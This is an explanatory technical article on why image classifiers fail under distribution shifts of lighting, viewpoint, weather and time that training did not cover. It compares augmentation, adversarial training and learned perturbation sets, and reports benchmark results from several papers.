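# Foreseen and unforeseen variation: why machine learning models fail on changes of viewpoint and time that training did not cover

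## What is the difference between a foreseen and an unforeseen variation?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "chair" or "traffic sign". Its developers collect many correctly labelled photographs, called the training set, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. They then check the classifier on a test set of other labelled photographs that the algorithm never used. If it labels 90 per cent of these correctly, they expect it to do about as well on new photographs.

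That expectation holds only while the new photographs come from the same mixture as the old ones. Developers usually gather one collection and split it at random, so both parts contain the same mixture of objects, cameras, backgrounds and light. In statistics, such a mixture is described as a probability distribution over inputs and labels. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Data from the same source and period as the training set are called in-distribution, and other data are called out-of-distribution. Robustness is a model's ability to keep working when a shift occurs.

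Models routinely meet conditions that differ from their training data. One system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease did as well as certified eye specialists during development, but in a field study in Thai clinics it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor. Operators may not notice such a failure after release. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that correct labels for new data often arrive late or never. Operators therefore watch the inputs for change, but a change in the inputs does not show how accuracy has been affected.

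A variation is a change in the input, such as a change of lighting, viewpoint or time period, that people expect a model to handle. Developers can train a model for some variations in advance but not others, depending on what they know about the change.

### Three states of knowledge

In the most favourable case, a formula describes the variation. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, write it as a function $G(x, \delta)$, which they call a model of natural variation. The function takes the original image $x$ and a number or list of numbers $\delta$ that sets the kind or amount of change, and returns the altered image.

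Image noise has such a formula. A digital image is a long list of numbers, and noise adds a little to each, so $G(x, \delta) = x + \delta$, where the size of $\delta$ must not exceed some limit $\epsilon$. Rotation in the image plane, like turning a print on a table, has the formula $G(x, \delta) = R(\delta)x$, where the rotation matrix $R(\delta)$ determines every pixel's new position from the angle $\delta$. Robey and colleagues also give an example with handwritten digits. A few lines of code recolour every pixel at or below a brightness of 12, so three numbers (red, green and blue) set the background colour behind the same digit.

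The formula also needs a stated range for $\delta$. Rotating a 6 by half a turn makes it a 9, so training a digit reader on all angles from 0 to $2\pi$ will teach it to treat the two as the same.

No such formula exists for a change of lighting if all you have is a photograph. How a room would look with the lamp moved to the window depends on the shape and surface of everything in it, which a single photograph records only indirectly. But a photographer can keep the camera still and change the light. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses a collection made this way, with a thousand scenes each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. Any two photographs of one scene are paired examples, meaning two records of the same thing that differ only in the variation being studied.

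From these pairs Wong and Kolter train a generator $g(z, x)$, a neural network that takes a photograph $x$ and a list of numbers $z$ and returns the scene in a different light. Letting $z$ range over all lists up to a certain length gives

$$S(x) = \{g(z, x) : \|z\| \le \epsilon\}.$$

This is a perturbation set, the set of all altered versions of $x$ that a model has to handle. Unlike a set defined by a formula, a learned set can miss alterations that really occur. Wong and Kolter check for this by taking a real altered photograph and searching for the closest image that the generator can produce. For lighting, the average error was 0.006, which they regard as low. However, the check covers only the kinds of light the photographers used, and a generator may do worse on a light unlike any of those 25.

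Robey and colleagues' generators learn from unlabelled images of two conditions, such as clear weather and snow, without needing pairs that show the same traffic sign in both. Wong and Kolter argue that pairs allow more targeted and more complex alterations. Both methods produce a function that generates the variation on demand. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) keeps the same function $G$ and places no restriction on the source of variation, as long as $G$ can capture it.

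In the hardest case, the trainer has neither a formula for the change nor paired examples of it, and knows only that later data will differ. For example, if all the training photographs show chairs from standing height, none of them shows the underside, and rearranging their pixels will not reveal it. Portraits from a later decade will also differ from the training data, because hairstyles, clothes and cameras will all have changed together in ways that nobody can list beforehand.

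Someone could collect the missing views of the chair by photographing it from other angles, but nobody can collect data from the next decade yet. *Adaptive Sampling for Probabilistic Forecasting under Distribution Shift* (2023) makes this distinction for time series forecasts. Its method can handle a shift that began before the forecast date, whether or not it had ended by then. It cannot handle a shift that falls entirely within the forecast period, because past data contain no information about it. *Tutorial* (2019), an introduction to safe and reliable machine learning, makes the more general point that developers usually cannot get data from every environment where a model may be used, because some environments may not have been specified or may lie in the future.

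A variation is foreseen if the trainer has a known transformation or paired examples that describe it, so that training can target it. It is unforeseen if the trainer has neither. Noise and rotation in the plane are foreseen for almost every trainer, and lighting is foreseen for a trainer with suitable photographs. The chair seen from below and the later portraits are unforeseen.

### Synthetic and natural shifts

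Researchers more often sort shifts by where the test images come from. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift synthetic if someone made it by modifying existing images, and natural if the images are unmodified. Both synthetic and natural shifts can be foreseen or unforeseen, even though people who modify images generally have a formula for doing so.

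| | Synthetic shift (modified images) | Natural shift (unmodified images) |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseen** | Simulated fog | Real fog, photographed in pairs |
| **Unforeseen** | A new kind of artificial perturbation | A freshly collected test set |

Simulated fog is foreseen because it has a formula. Fog dims the light from an object and adds a grey glow of its own, and both effects grow with distance. If $J$ is the brightness of a point in clear air, $A$ the brightness of the fog, $d$ the distance and $\beta$ the density of the fog, the camera records

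$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d}).$$

So $\beta$ plays the role of $\delta$. But adding the fog requires knowing $d$, the distance to every point in the photograph, as *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) makes clear. The same paper notes that completely simulated images cannot replace real recordings where safety is at stake. Robey and colleagues go further and write that no analytic model exists for changing the weather in an image. The formula does not really contradict them, because it describes only what fog does to light on its way to the camera and leaves out the rest of a foggy day, such as wet roads and headlights. A trainer who has the formula has foreseen simulated fog but may still be unprepared for real fog.

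Real fog becomes a foreseen variation when the same scene is photographed with and without it. *End-to-End Single Image Fog Removal using Enhanced Cycle Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2019) uses 200 outdoor scenes from the archives of fixed webcams, each with one clear image and four at different densities of fog. All the images of a scene come from within a single year, but the season may differ between the clear image and the foggy ones, so the pairs fall slightly short of the definition. *WeatherProof* (2024) has a much larger set, with 147,800 paired training images that cover rain, snow and fog and differ very little in the underlying scene. None of these photographs were altered, so the shift is natural.

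*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces four new adversarial attacks, which are alterations optimised to make a classifier fail. Most defences at the time were trained on small, bounded noise. The new attacks instead overlay fog patterns, draw snowflakes, cover the image with a texture called Gabor noise, or disturb the compressed JPEG version of the picture. Kang and colleagues combined these with two older attacks into a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, and asked developers who use it not to train on any of the six. Each attack has an exact procedure and public code, so the attacks remain unforeseen only because developers agree not to train on them.

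ImageNetV2 is an example of natural variation. It reproduces, with new photographs, the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used as a standard test in image recognition. The new photographs may differ from the originals in the composition of scenes, the types of object or the light. Taori and colleagues observe that nobody can define such differences precisely, because nobody created them.

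Whether a variation is foreseen depends on the trainer's knowledge, so it can differ between two teams on the same day, and it can change. Lighting became a foreseen variation for many trainers when the thousand-scene collection appeared. A furniture company with three-dimensional models of its chairs could render them from below and so foresee a viewpoint that others do not. An ImageNet-UA attack becomes foreseen once a developer trains on it, and the developer's score on that attack then no longer measures how well the classifier handles unforeseen attacks. Changes over time are harder to foresee, because models trained on portraits from the 2030s will be used on portraits made later.

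### A new kind of change, or more of a known one

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, give the two words a formal definition for adversarial attacks. For each image $x$, let $N(x)$ be the set of altered versions that an attacker may use. The risk of a model $f$ is then

$$L_N(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell(f(x'), y)\Big],$$

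where $y$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is a loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. In words, it is the loss on the worst altered version of each image, averaged over images. Let $S$ be the set that the trainer used and $T$ the set that the attacker uses later. Dai and colleagues call the attacker foreseen if $T$ lies inside $S$, and unforeseen if $T$ contains all of $S$ and more.

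The reason for drawing the line there is an inequality. If $T$ lies inside $S$, the worst case in $T$ cannot be worse than the worst case in $S$, so $L_T(f) \le L_S(f)$ and a low risk in training carries over. If $T$ is the larger set, then $L_T(f) \ge L_S(f)$, and the definition puts no ceiling on the difference. With $\hat{L}_S$ for the risk that the trainer measures on a finite number of examples, the total gap splits in two:

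$$L_T(f) - \hat{L}_S(f) = \big[L_T(f) - L_S(f)\big] + \big[L_S(f) - \hat{L}_S(f)\big].$$

More training examples usually shrink the right-hand bracket. The left-hand bracket comes from variations that training left out, so more examples of the variations already covered won't necessarily shrink it.

In practice this definition of "unforeseen" covers two rather different situations. Suppose a trainer has rotated the training images by up to 15 degrees. If the classifier then meets images at 40 degrees, $T$ is larger than $S$, but the trainer already has the formula and need only widen the range. This is a foreseen kind of change at an untrained strength. If the classifier meets fog as well as rotation, no angle will produce the fog, and the trainer needs a new formula or new photographs. Only the fog is an unforeseen variation in the sense defined earlier. (Images with fog and no rotation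 would fall outside both of Dai and colleagues' definitions, as neither set would contain the other.)

Earlier papers mixed the two situations, as Dai and colleagues complain. Some used "unforeseen" for stronger versions of the trained perturbation, and others used it for any attack absent from training, whether or not it was stronger. Testing only weak perturbations can also hide a model's failure on a new kind. Kang and colleagues trained a classifier against one type of bounded noise and then tested it on elastically warped images. The defence seemed to work against slight warping, but stronger warping showed that the robustness had not transferred.

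### What a claim of robustness has to specify

"Foreseen" and "unforeseen" have no fixed technical meaning, so readers have to check what each writer means. Taori and colleagues refer to "well-characterized" modifications. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) refers to "anticipated" and "unanticipated" shifts. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks whose specifications nobody knows beforehand.

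"Unseen" is the most ambiguous of these words. Robey and colleagues apply it to changes of weather and light, even though they learn a function $G$ for those changes. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) recommends assessing whether a task is likely to undergo unseen shifts before choosing a method, and designing for the shifts one anticipates. A shift can therefore be both anticipated and unseen. For example, someone who trains a portrait classifier anticipates that fashions will change, but this alone gives them neither a formula for the change nor a pair of examples showing it.

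Philosophers of science have proposed a definition that makes it easier to compare such claims. On their account robustness is a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. A claim must also name a domain, meaning the range of changes to the modifier that it covers, and a tolerance, meaning how far the target may move. The target is robust if no intervention on the modifier within the domain moves the target further than the tolerance allows. If $A$ is a classifier's accuracy in the usual setting and $A_m$ its accuracy once someone has set the modifier to $m$, the condition is

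$$|A - A_m| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \text{ in the domain.}$$

The intervention can be hypothetical, as long as we can work out or reasonably estimate its effect. Every $m$ counts equally, so a single setting where performance falls makes the claim false, however rare that setting is. The claim is meaningless unless it specifies a domain, because every model performs worse on some data.

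For a foreseen variation, a developer can specify every part of the claim. The target might be accuracy on chairs, the modifier the angle of the image, the domain 15 degrees either way and the tolerance two percentage points. Anyone can then rotate the test images and check whether the claim holds. For an unforeseen variation, a domain such as "portraits from later decades" does not specify which settings to test. The most a developer can do is name the collections on which the model was tested and report the accuracy on each.

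How far one such result supports a wider claim is an empirical question, and recent evidence from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward, suggests caution. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) changed one part of the learning environment at a time in small artificial grid worlds, and also examined published benchmark results. The ranking of the methods depended on which part changed, and no method came out best under every change. Grid worlds are very different from photographs, but the paper's conclusion does not depend on them. Strong performance under one shift does not establish robustness under others, so a claim of robustness should list the changes tested.

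## How is a model trained against a variation that can be specified?

A trainer who has a function $G(x, \delta)$ for a variation can make as many altered copies of the training images as time allows. Each copy normally keeps the original's label, because a chair in dim light is still a chair. Data augmentation uses random values of $\delta$, while worst-case training searches for the values that the classifier handles worst. If no formula for $G$ exists, the trainer must first learn it from photographs, and any error in the learned function ends up in the classifier's training data.

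### Training on random alterations

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters $w$, the classifier's internal numbers, to make the average loss on the training examples as small as possible. Data augmentation averages over the variation as well:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\ell(f_w(G(x,\delta)),\, y)\big].$$

Here $f_w$ is the classifier with parameters $w$, and the inner average is over values of $\delta$ drawn at random from a range the trainer chose. Each time an image is used in training, the program draws a new $\delta$, such as a rotation of 7 degrees, alters the image and updates $w$ on the result as usual. A variant called AugMix applies several random alterations and blends the results into one image.

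The trainer needs to know $G$ and the range in advance. When $G$ is a formula, the extra computing is small.

Even lamplight has a formula if the trainer has the right images. Light adds up, so an image of an object under two lamps is the sum of the images under each lamp alone, as long as the pixel values are proportional to the amount of light. *Dior* (2026), which trains a program to relight images, uses this rule to vary its training data. Leaving out colour, the rule is

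$$B = \sum_p w_p B_p + B_{\text{env}}, \qquad w_p \ge 0,$$

where $B_p$ is the image lit only from position $p$, $B_{\text{env}}$ is the light from the surroundings, and the weights $w_p$ play the part of $\delta$. The rule can dim one lamp and brighten another. It can't move a lamp to a position for which no image exists.

Augmentation trains a model to perform well on average, so the model can still fail in particular cases. Suppose a classifier recognises a chair at every whole angle from −15 to 15 degrees except 14. Its error over the 31 angles is about 3 per cent, which leaves little for augmentation to correct, but the classifier is not robust to all rotations up to 15 degrees.

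### Training on the worst alteration

Worst-case training, also called adversarial training, replaces the average over $\delta$ with a maximum:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(f_w(G(x,\delta)),\, y)\Big].$$

$\Delta$ is the permitted range of $\delta$. The inner problem is to find the alteration of each image that gives the highest loss, and the outer problem is to find the parameters that make this highest loss small. Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a neural network, so training alternates between approximate solutions:

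1. Take a batch of training images and set $\delta$ to zero for each.
2. Compute the loss on $G(x, \delta)$ and its gradient with respect to $\delta$, which gives the direction in which a small change of $\delta$ raises the loss fastest.
3. Move $\delta$ a short way in that direction. If it has left $\Delta$, move it back to the nearest permitted point.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
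5. Hold $\delta$ fixed and change $w$ slightly, so that the loss on these altered images falls.

Steps 2 to 4 are the inner loop, and step 5 belongs to the outer loop. The program must repeat the search for every batch because the hardest $\delta$ changes as $w$ changes. Each pass through the inner loop takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with a seven-pass search takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. The method works for any $\delta$ that a program can vary smoothly, including the camera's position if the trainer has a three-dimensional model of the object.

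If the final worst-case loss over $\Delta$ is low, it is also low over every smaller set of alterations inside $\Delta$, by the inequality in the previous section. But the search may stop at an alteration that is bad but not the worst, so testers search more thoroughly than trainers do. Wong and Kolter, for example, take 7 steps in training and 50 in testing. They report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the longer search.

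Worst-case training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Papers on it seldom show this loss, because they report the accuracy of the defended classifier but not that of an undefended one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with undefended models of the same or a similar architecture. The defended models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and 8.5 points on ImageNet. Those figures are for defences against small changes to every pixel. For defences against a weaker type of pixel noise, the average loss on CIFAR-10 was 3.5 points. Only two of the defended models beat their undefended counterparts, both by less than half a point.

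About half of Bunzel's comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Among the exact matches alone, average accuracy losses range from 4 to 14 points. All 186 models defend against tiny changes to pixels, so the figures don't measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained against fog or lamplight. For some natural variations, the loss is much smaller.

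### Learning the variation from pairs

Both methods can use a learned $G$ in place of a formula. Wong and Kolter learn theirs from paired examples with a conditional variational autoencoder.

An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the list. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder returns a mean and a spread for each number, and the program draws $z$ at random from that distribution. The decoder therefore trains on many slightly different lists for each image, and nearby lists come to produce similar images. In a conditional variational autoencoder, the decoder also receives a second input, here the original photograph $x$, and has to produce the altered photograph $\tilde{x}$. Since $x$ already shows the furniture, $z$ only has to describe what changed.

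A third network, called the prior, receives $x$ alone and returns a distribution over lists. Training adjusts all three networks to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid \tilde{x}, x)}\big[\log p(\tilde{x} \mid z, x)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tilde{x}, x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big).$$

The left-hand term is high when the decoder rebuilds $\tilde{x}$ accurately. The right-hand term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution $q$, based on both photographs, is from the prior's distribution $p(z \mid x)$, based on the original alone. Because this term is subtracted, training pushes the two distributions together. They need to be close because the trainer will later want to alter photographs that have no partner. The encoder can't be used on those, so the decoder has to produce realistic results from lists drawn around the prior's distribution.

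The radius $\epsilon$ of the perturbation set is a distance from the prior's mean, measured in units of the prior's spread. Wong and Kolter choose $\epsilon$ by encoding held-out pairs and taking the smallest radius that contains all the encodings.

They require two properties of the resulting set. The *necessary subset* property requires that, for a real pair, the set contains some image within a small error of $\tilde{x}$. Worst-case training depends on this property because a search cannot find an alteration that the set leaves out. The *sufficient likelihood* property requires that random draws from the set give real alterations a high probability. Data augmentation depends on this property because a set may contain the right image but almost never produce it.

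Wong and Kolter prove that training the autoencoder well ensures both properties, with error bounds that depend on the two terms above. The bound on the average error is looser by an exponential factor. The proofs don't bound how unrealistic the least realistic member of the set can be. The error can be very small on average and still be large at a few points, and worst-case training searches for such points. Wong and Kolter accept this because, they argue, a set that is too large is generally better for defence than one that is too small.

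After a trial on handwritten digits, the method was applied to CIFAR-10 with 12 artificial corruptions, including fog, snow, motion blur and heavy JPEG compression, each at its highest strength. These corruptions have formulas, but the autoencoder received only pairs of clean and corrupted images. Ordinary training gave 95.2 per cent accuracy on clean images and 67.0 per cent on corrupted ones. Adding the corrupted images to the training data raised accuracy on corrupted images to 87.7 per cent but lowered accuracy on clean ones to 90.6. Worst-case training over the learned set gave 94.6 per cent on clean images, only 0.6 points below ordinary training, and 90.3 per cent on corrupted ones. Training on random draws from the learned set did about as well, with 94.5 and 90.5 per cent.

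The difference between random and worst-case training appeared when Wong and Kolter tested the classifiers on the most damaging corruption they could find in the learned set. At a radius that covers half of the real corruptions, robust accuracy was 37.2 per cent after augmentation with the corrupted images, 63.3 after random draws from the learned set and 66.1 after worst-case training. (Their text gives the first figure as 17.8 per cent, but their table lists that number for a larger radius.) At the radius that covers three quarters of the corruptions, the three figures were 17.8, 43.4 and 55.6. The classifier also did better on three corruptions not used in training, though these were closely related to the 12.

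Learning the set took 22 hours on one graphics card, and worst-case training took another 28.

### From photographs of rooms to a trained classifier

Wong and Kolter's other main experiment uses the thousand scenes photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The classifier labels every pixel with its material, such as fabric, plastic or paper.

Nothing in a room moves between its photographs, so one map of the materials applies to all 25. None of the 25 counts as the unaltered original, so the program draws random pairs and learns to turn either photograph into the other. Each room gives 25 × 24 = 600 ordered pairs. Wong and Kolter set aside 30 rooms for the final test and 25 for choosing settings.

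The autoencoder trains on photographs reduced to 125 by 187 pixels and represents each change of light as a list of 256 numbers. The radius of the set is then set to 17 using held-out pairs, and half of the real changes of light fall within 7.35. On unfamiliar rooms, the average error relative to the real photograph was 0.049 for an image drawn at random from the set and 0.006 for the closest image in the set.

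The program then trains the classifier. For each batch of rooms, it starts from the centre of the set, searches for the list $z$ whose lighting causes the most mistakes, and adjusts the classifier on the relit photographs. The autoencoder took 16 hours to train on one graphics card, and the classifier took 12.

| Trained on | Real light, new rooms | Worst light within 7.35 | Worst light within 17 |
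|---|---|---|---|
| One lighting direction | 37.2 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
| All the real photographs | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Random light from the learned set | 41.5 | 35.5 | 24.7 |
| Worst light from the learned set | 41.7 | 39.4 | 35.4 |

The figures are percentages of pixels labelled correctly, and all are low because recognising materials at this size is hard. On real light in new rooms, the plain photographs gave the best result by 3.5 points, so the learned set is no help to someone who cares only about that case. It did raise worst-case accuracy from 27.1 to 35.4. The worst-case column probably includes light harsher than any real lamp would give, since the worst images at radius 17 have dark shadows that hide parts of the room.

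These robust accuracies depend on how good the search was, a dependence that randomised smoothing removes. The program relights a photograph thousands of times at random and takes a majority vote for each pixel. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees (with a stated small chance of error) that no light within a certain radius changes the answer. For the rooms, Wong and Kolter guaranteed correct answers for 12.4 per cent of pixels at radius 7.35, and accuracy under real light fell to 30.7 per cent. The guarantee covers only light that the autoencoder can produce. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) uses a similar vote over generated new views of radar images.

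### Learning the variation from two unmatched collections

Paired photographs are often out of reach, and Robey and colleagues do without them. They take an unlabelled collection $A$ of images in the usual condition and another, $B$, in the changed one, and look for the function whose output, taken as a whole, resembles $B$:

$$\min_\theta \; d\big(P_B,\; G_\theta \,\#\, (P_A \times P_\Delta)\big).$$

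$P_A$ and $P_B$ are the distributions of the two collections, $\theta$ are the generator's parameters, and $d$ measures the distance between two distributions. The expression after the comma is the distribution of images that $G_\theta$ produces from a random image in $A$ and a random $\delta$.

To solve this, they use MUNIT, an existing system that splits each image into a code for the content, such as the sign, and a code for the condition, such as the amount of snow. Its generator learns to produce images that a separate network, trained to detect generated images, cannot tell from real ones. To vary the weather, the program keeps the content code and draws a new condition code, which serves as $\delta$. A condition code of two numbers was enough for small images of digits, and eight were enough for ImageNet photographs.

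Matching two collections constrains a function less than matching pairs does. A function that turned clear stop signs into snowy speed-limit signs, and clear speed-limit signs into snowy stop signs, could still produce the right overall mixture. Separating content from condition discourages such swaps, but Robey and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a faithful $G$. To test how much this matters, they saved a generator at eight points between 10 and 4,000 training steps and trained a classifier with each version. The earliest generator produced noise, and the classifier trained with it was no better than an ordinary one. Accuracy rose as the generators improved.

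With $G$ in hand, whether known or learned, Robey and colleagues offer three ways to train:

- *Model-based data augmentation* (MDA) draws $k$ random values of $\delta$ for each image and trains on all the results.
- *Model-based robust training* (MRT) draws random values $k$ times for a whole batch and trains on the draw with the highest total loss.
- *Model-based adversarial training* (MAT) takes $k$ gradient steps towards a higher loss, as in the inner loop above. It needs a $G$ that the program can differentiate.

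All three can also include the loss on the unaltered images, with a weight between 0 and 1, to limit the drop in accuracy on those images.

| Test | Ordinary training | Another method | Model-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, heaviest snow | 60.9 | 61.8 (worst-case pixel noise) | 70.7 (MRT) |
| Traffic signs, heaviest haze | 47.5 | 53.4 (worst-case pixel noise) | 70.1 (MRT) |
| House numbers, dark to bright | 30.5 | 60.1 (ADDA) | 70.9 (MRT) |
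| ImageNet photographs, artificial snow | 20.9 | 1.1 (AugMix) | 31.1 (MDA) |
| ImageNet photographs, artificial fog | 8.7 | 29.1 (AugMix) | 24.6 (MDA) |

The traffic signs come from the CURE-TSR dataset, which grades the strength of each condition from 0 to 5. Robey and colleagues trained their generator on levels 0 and 2 and tested at level 5, so the kind of change was foreseen but training did not cover its strength. The competing methods had the advantage of labelled images at level 2, while MRT had only unlabelled ones. ADDA, in the row on house numbers, adapts a classifier using unlabelled images of the new condition.

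The ImageNet rows cover 50 classes, so random guessing would score 2 per cent. AugMix scored below that on snow, contrast and brightness, which suggests that those runs went wrong and makes them a poor basis for comparison. On fog, where AugMix worked, it beat MDA by 4.5 points. Ordinary training is a more reliable baseline, and model-based training beat it by 10 to 40 points in these five rows.

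A learned generator can also be reused on another dataset. Robey and colleagues trained one to change brightness on one collection of traffic signs, then used it to train a classifier on another, which raised accuracy on the shifted images from 47.6 to 73.0 per cent. They also chained two generators, $G_1(G_2(x,\delta),\delta)$, to prepare a classifier for two changes at once. On ImageNet photographs with both higher brightness and lower contrast, this raised accuracy from 13.6 to 49.9 per cent, although the classifier's training data contained no image with both changes.

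### Ten methods on one test

In all these comparisons, researchers tested their own method. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and Caceres (2024), in *Towards Robustness to Natural Variations and Distribution Shift*, compared ten methods, three of them their own combinations. They trained a small network on dark images from SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits from street photographs, and tested it on dark, medium and bright images. They repeated each training run five times with different random starting points.

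| Method | Dark | Medium | Bright | Calibration error, bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 67.4 | 44.3 | 47.8 |
| Worst-case pixel noise | 89.4 | 75.6 | 50.7 | 36.2 |
| Random brightness | 87.3 | 86.6 | 77.7 | 19.0 |
| AugMix | 88.9 | 86.9 | 82.6 | 7.8 |
| MDA | 83.9 | 84.8 | 78.4 | 7.7 |
| MRT | 86.3 | 85.2 | 79.8 | 7.0 |
| MAT | 87.7 | 85.9 | 80.3 | 5.5 |
| AugMix with MRT's selection | 88.9 | 86.5 | 82.7 | 5.8 |

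Calibration error measures the mismatch between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right. The two methods that did not train on changes of brightness did badly on bright images, even though one of them used the computationally intensive worst-case search. Every method that did train on brightness, including the two combinations not shown here, scored between 77 and 83 per cent on those images. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues do not say which of these methods is best.

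They also found no noticeable difference between learned and analytic versions of $G$. The test slightly favoured the analytic versions, because the bright test images came from the same software function that random brightness and AugMix used in training. MDA, MRT and MAT used a generator that Robey and colleagues had already trained. So learning a generator probably isn't worthwhile when a formula exists, but a learned one can come close to what a formula would have given when there is none. These conclusions rest on one small network and one simple variation.

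It is less clear whether to search for the worst $\delta$ or draw it at random. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that MAT's accuracy often varied less between runs than that of the random methods. Robey and colleagues found that MRT and MDA generally beat MAT, and that more search could lower accuracy. MAT scored 81.9 per cent on one brightness test with a single gradient step, and between 75.6 and 79.9 per cent with 5 to 50 steps. Gradient search has been the most effective approach against pixel noise, but a learned set has far fewer dimensions, so a few random draws cover much more of it. A long search may also end at unrealistic images.

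### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers keep this structure but use a different generator. *AtteConDA* (2026) uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image step by step, to produce rain, snow, fog and night-time versions of driving photographs. The model keeps the layout of each scene, so the labels for the road and the cars remain valid. The paper argues that mirroring, rotation and added noise provide more examples but cannot put reflections on a wet road.

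*UniRelight* (2025) does something similar for lighting, generating versions of a single input scene at dusk, at night and under other random lighting, and proposes them as extra training data for driving and robotics. It cannot switch a lamp within the scene on or off.

Real pairs remain scarce. *LightCrafter* (2026) describes videos of the same scene in different light as very difficult to acquire, and partly avoids the problem by reusing the 25-light room photographs. It estimates the shapes and materials in one photograph, uses them to render the room roughly in the light of a second photograph, and pairs the rendering with that second photograph. A network then learns to turn such renderings into realistic images.

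*StyleAT* (2026) applies worst-case training over a learned set to face recognition. It continues training an existing face recogniser on faces altered in a learned space. The training objective balances accuracy on unaltered faces, accuracy on altered ones and resistance to imperceptible pixel changes, which some of the alterations introduce by accident. Running the strongest version of the search at every training step could make training infeasible, so StyleAT uses a weaker version with few steps and a random starting point. A classifier trained only against a weak search still needs to be tested against a strong one.

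## Does robustness to specified variations carry over to natural ones?

A trainer can specify only a few variations in advance, so training on them is most useful if it also helps with others. Some researchers train a classifier on one artificial alteration and test it on different ones. Others test classifiers on unmodified photographs from a new source. Robustness partly carries over to other artificial alterations, but the training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images like those in the training set. Robustness has rarely carried over to new photographs. The clearest exceptions are photographs that differ from the training set in much the same way as the artificial alterations did.

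### From one attack to others

ImageNet-UA, the benchmark of attacks that developers agree not to train on, measures transfer between artificial alterations. For its original version, Kang and colleagues trained 48 classifiers on 100 of ImageNet's classes. They used eight kinds of attack, the six in the benchmark and two standard forms of bounded pixel noise. $L_\infty$ noise limits the change to each pixel to a fixed amount. $L_2$ noise limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the others change very little.

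Some attacks are much stronger than others, so raw accuracies are hard to compare. Kang and colleagues therefore divide a classifier's accuracy by what training on the attack itself can achieve. For an attack $A$ at six strengths $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_6$, the score is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_k \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k)}{\sum_k \mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)},$$

where Acc is the classifier's accuracy under the attack and ATA is the best accuracy that a classifier trained against $A$ reached at that strength. A score of 100 means that the classifier does as well as if its trainer had foreseen the attack. The average over the six benchmark attacks is called mUAR.

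An undefended classifier had an mUAR of 14.0. Training against $L_\infty$ noise with a limit of 4 (on a brightness scale of 0 to 255) raised it to 42.3. When Kang and colleagues increased the limit to 32, the classifier's score against $L_\infty$ noise rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but its mUAR fell to 31.8. Testing only against the trained attack would therefore have favoured the defence that did worse on average against the others.

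Training against $L_2$ noise worked better, raising mUAR to 50.7, but it lowered ordinary accuracy from 86.7 to 76.8 per cent. It helped substantially against every attack except fog. Training against both kinds of noise at once took twice the computation and reached only 50.9. Training directly on any one attack gave scores above 80 on that attack, so even the best general defence did far worse than knowing the attack in advance would have allowed.

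In a 2023 revision with Maximilian Kaufmann as first author, Kang and colleagues enlarged the collection to nineteen attacks and built the benchmark on eight of them. Four of the eight overlay wood grain, coloured polygons, snow or Gabor noise on the image. The others shift its colour channels in horizontal bands, pixelate it, warp it, or alter its JPEG version. The new score, UA2, is the plain average of a classifier's accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength, so it isn't comparable with mUAR.

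| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Under $L_\infty$ noise | Under the eight attacks (UA2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, trained on $L_\infty$ noise | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on $L_2$ noise | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, larger training set | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

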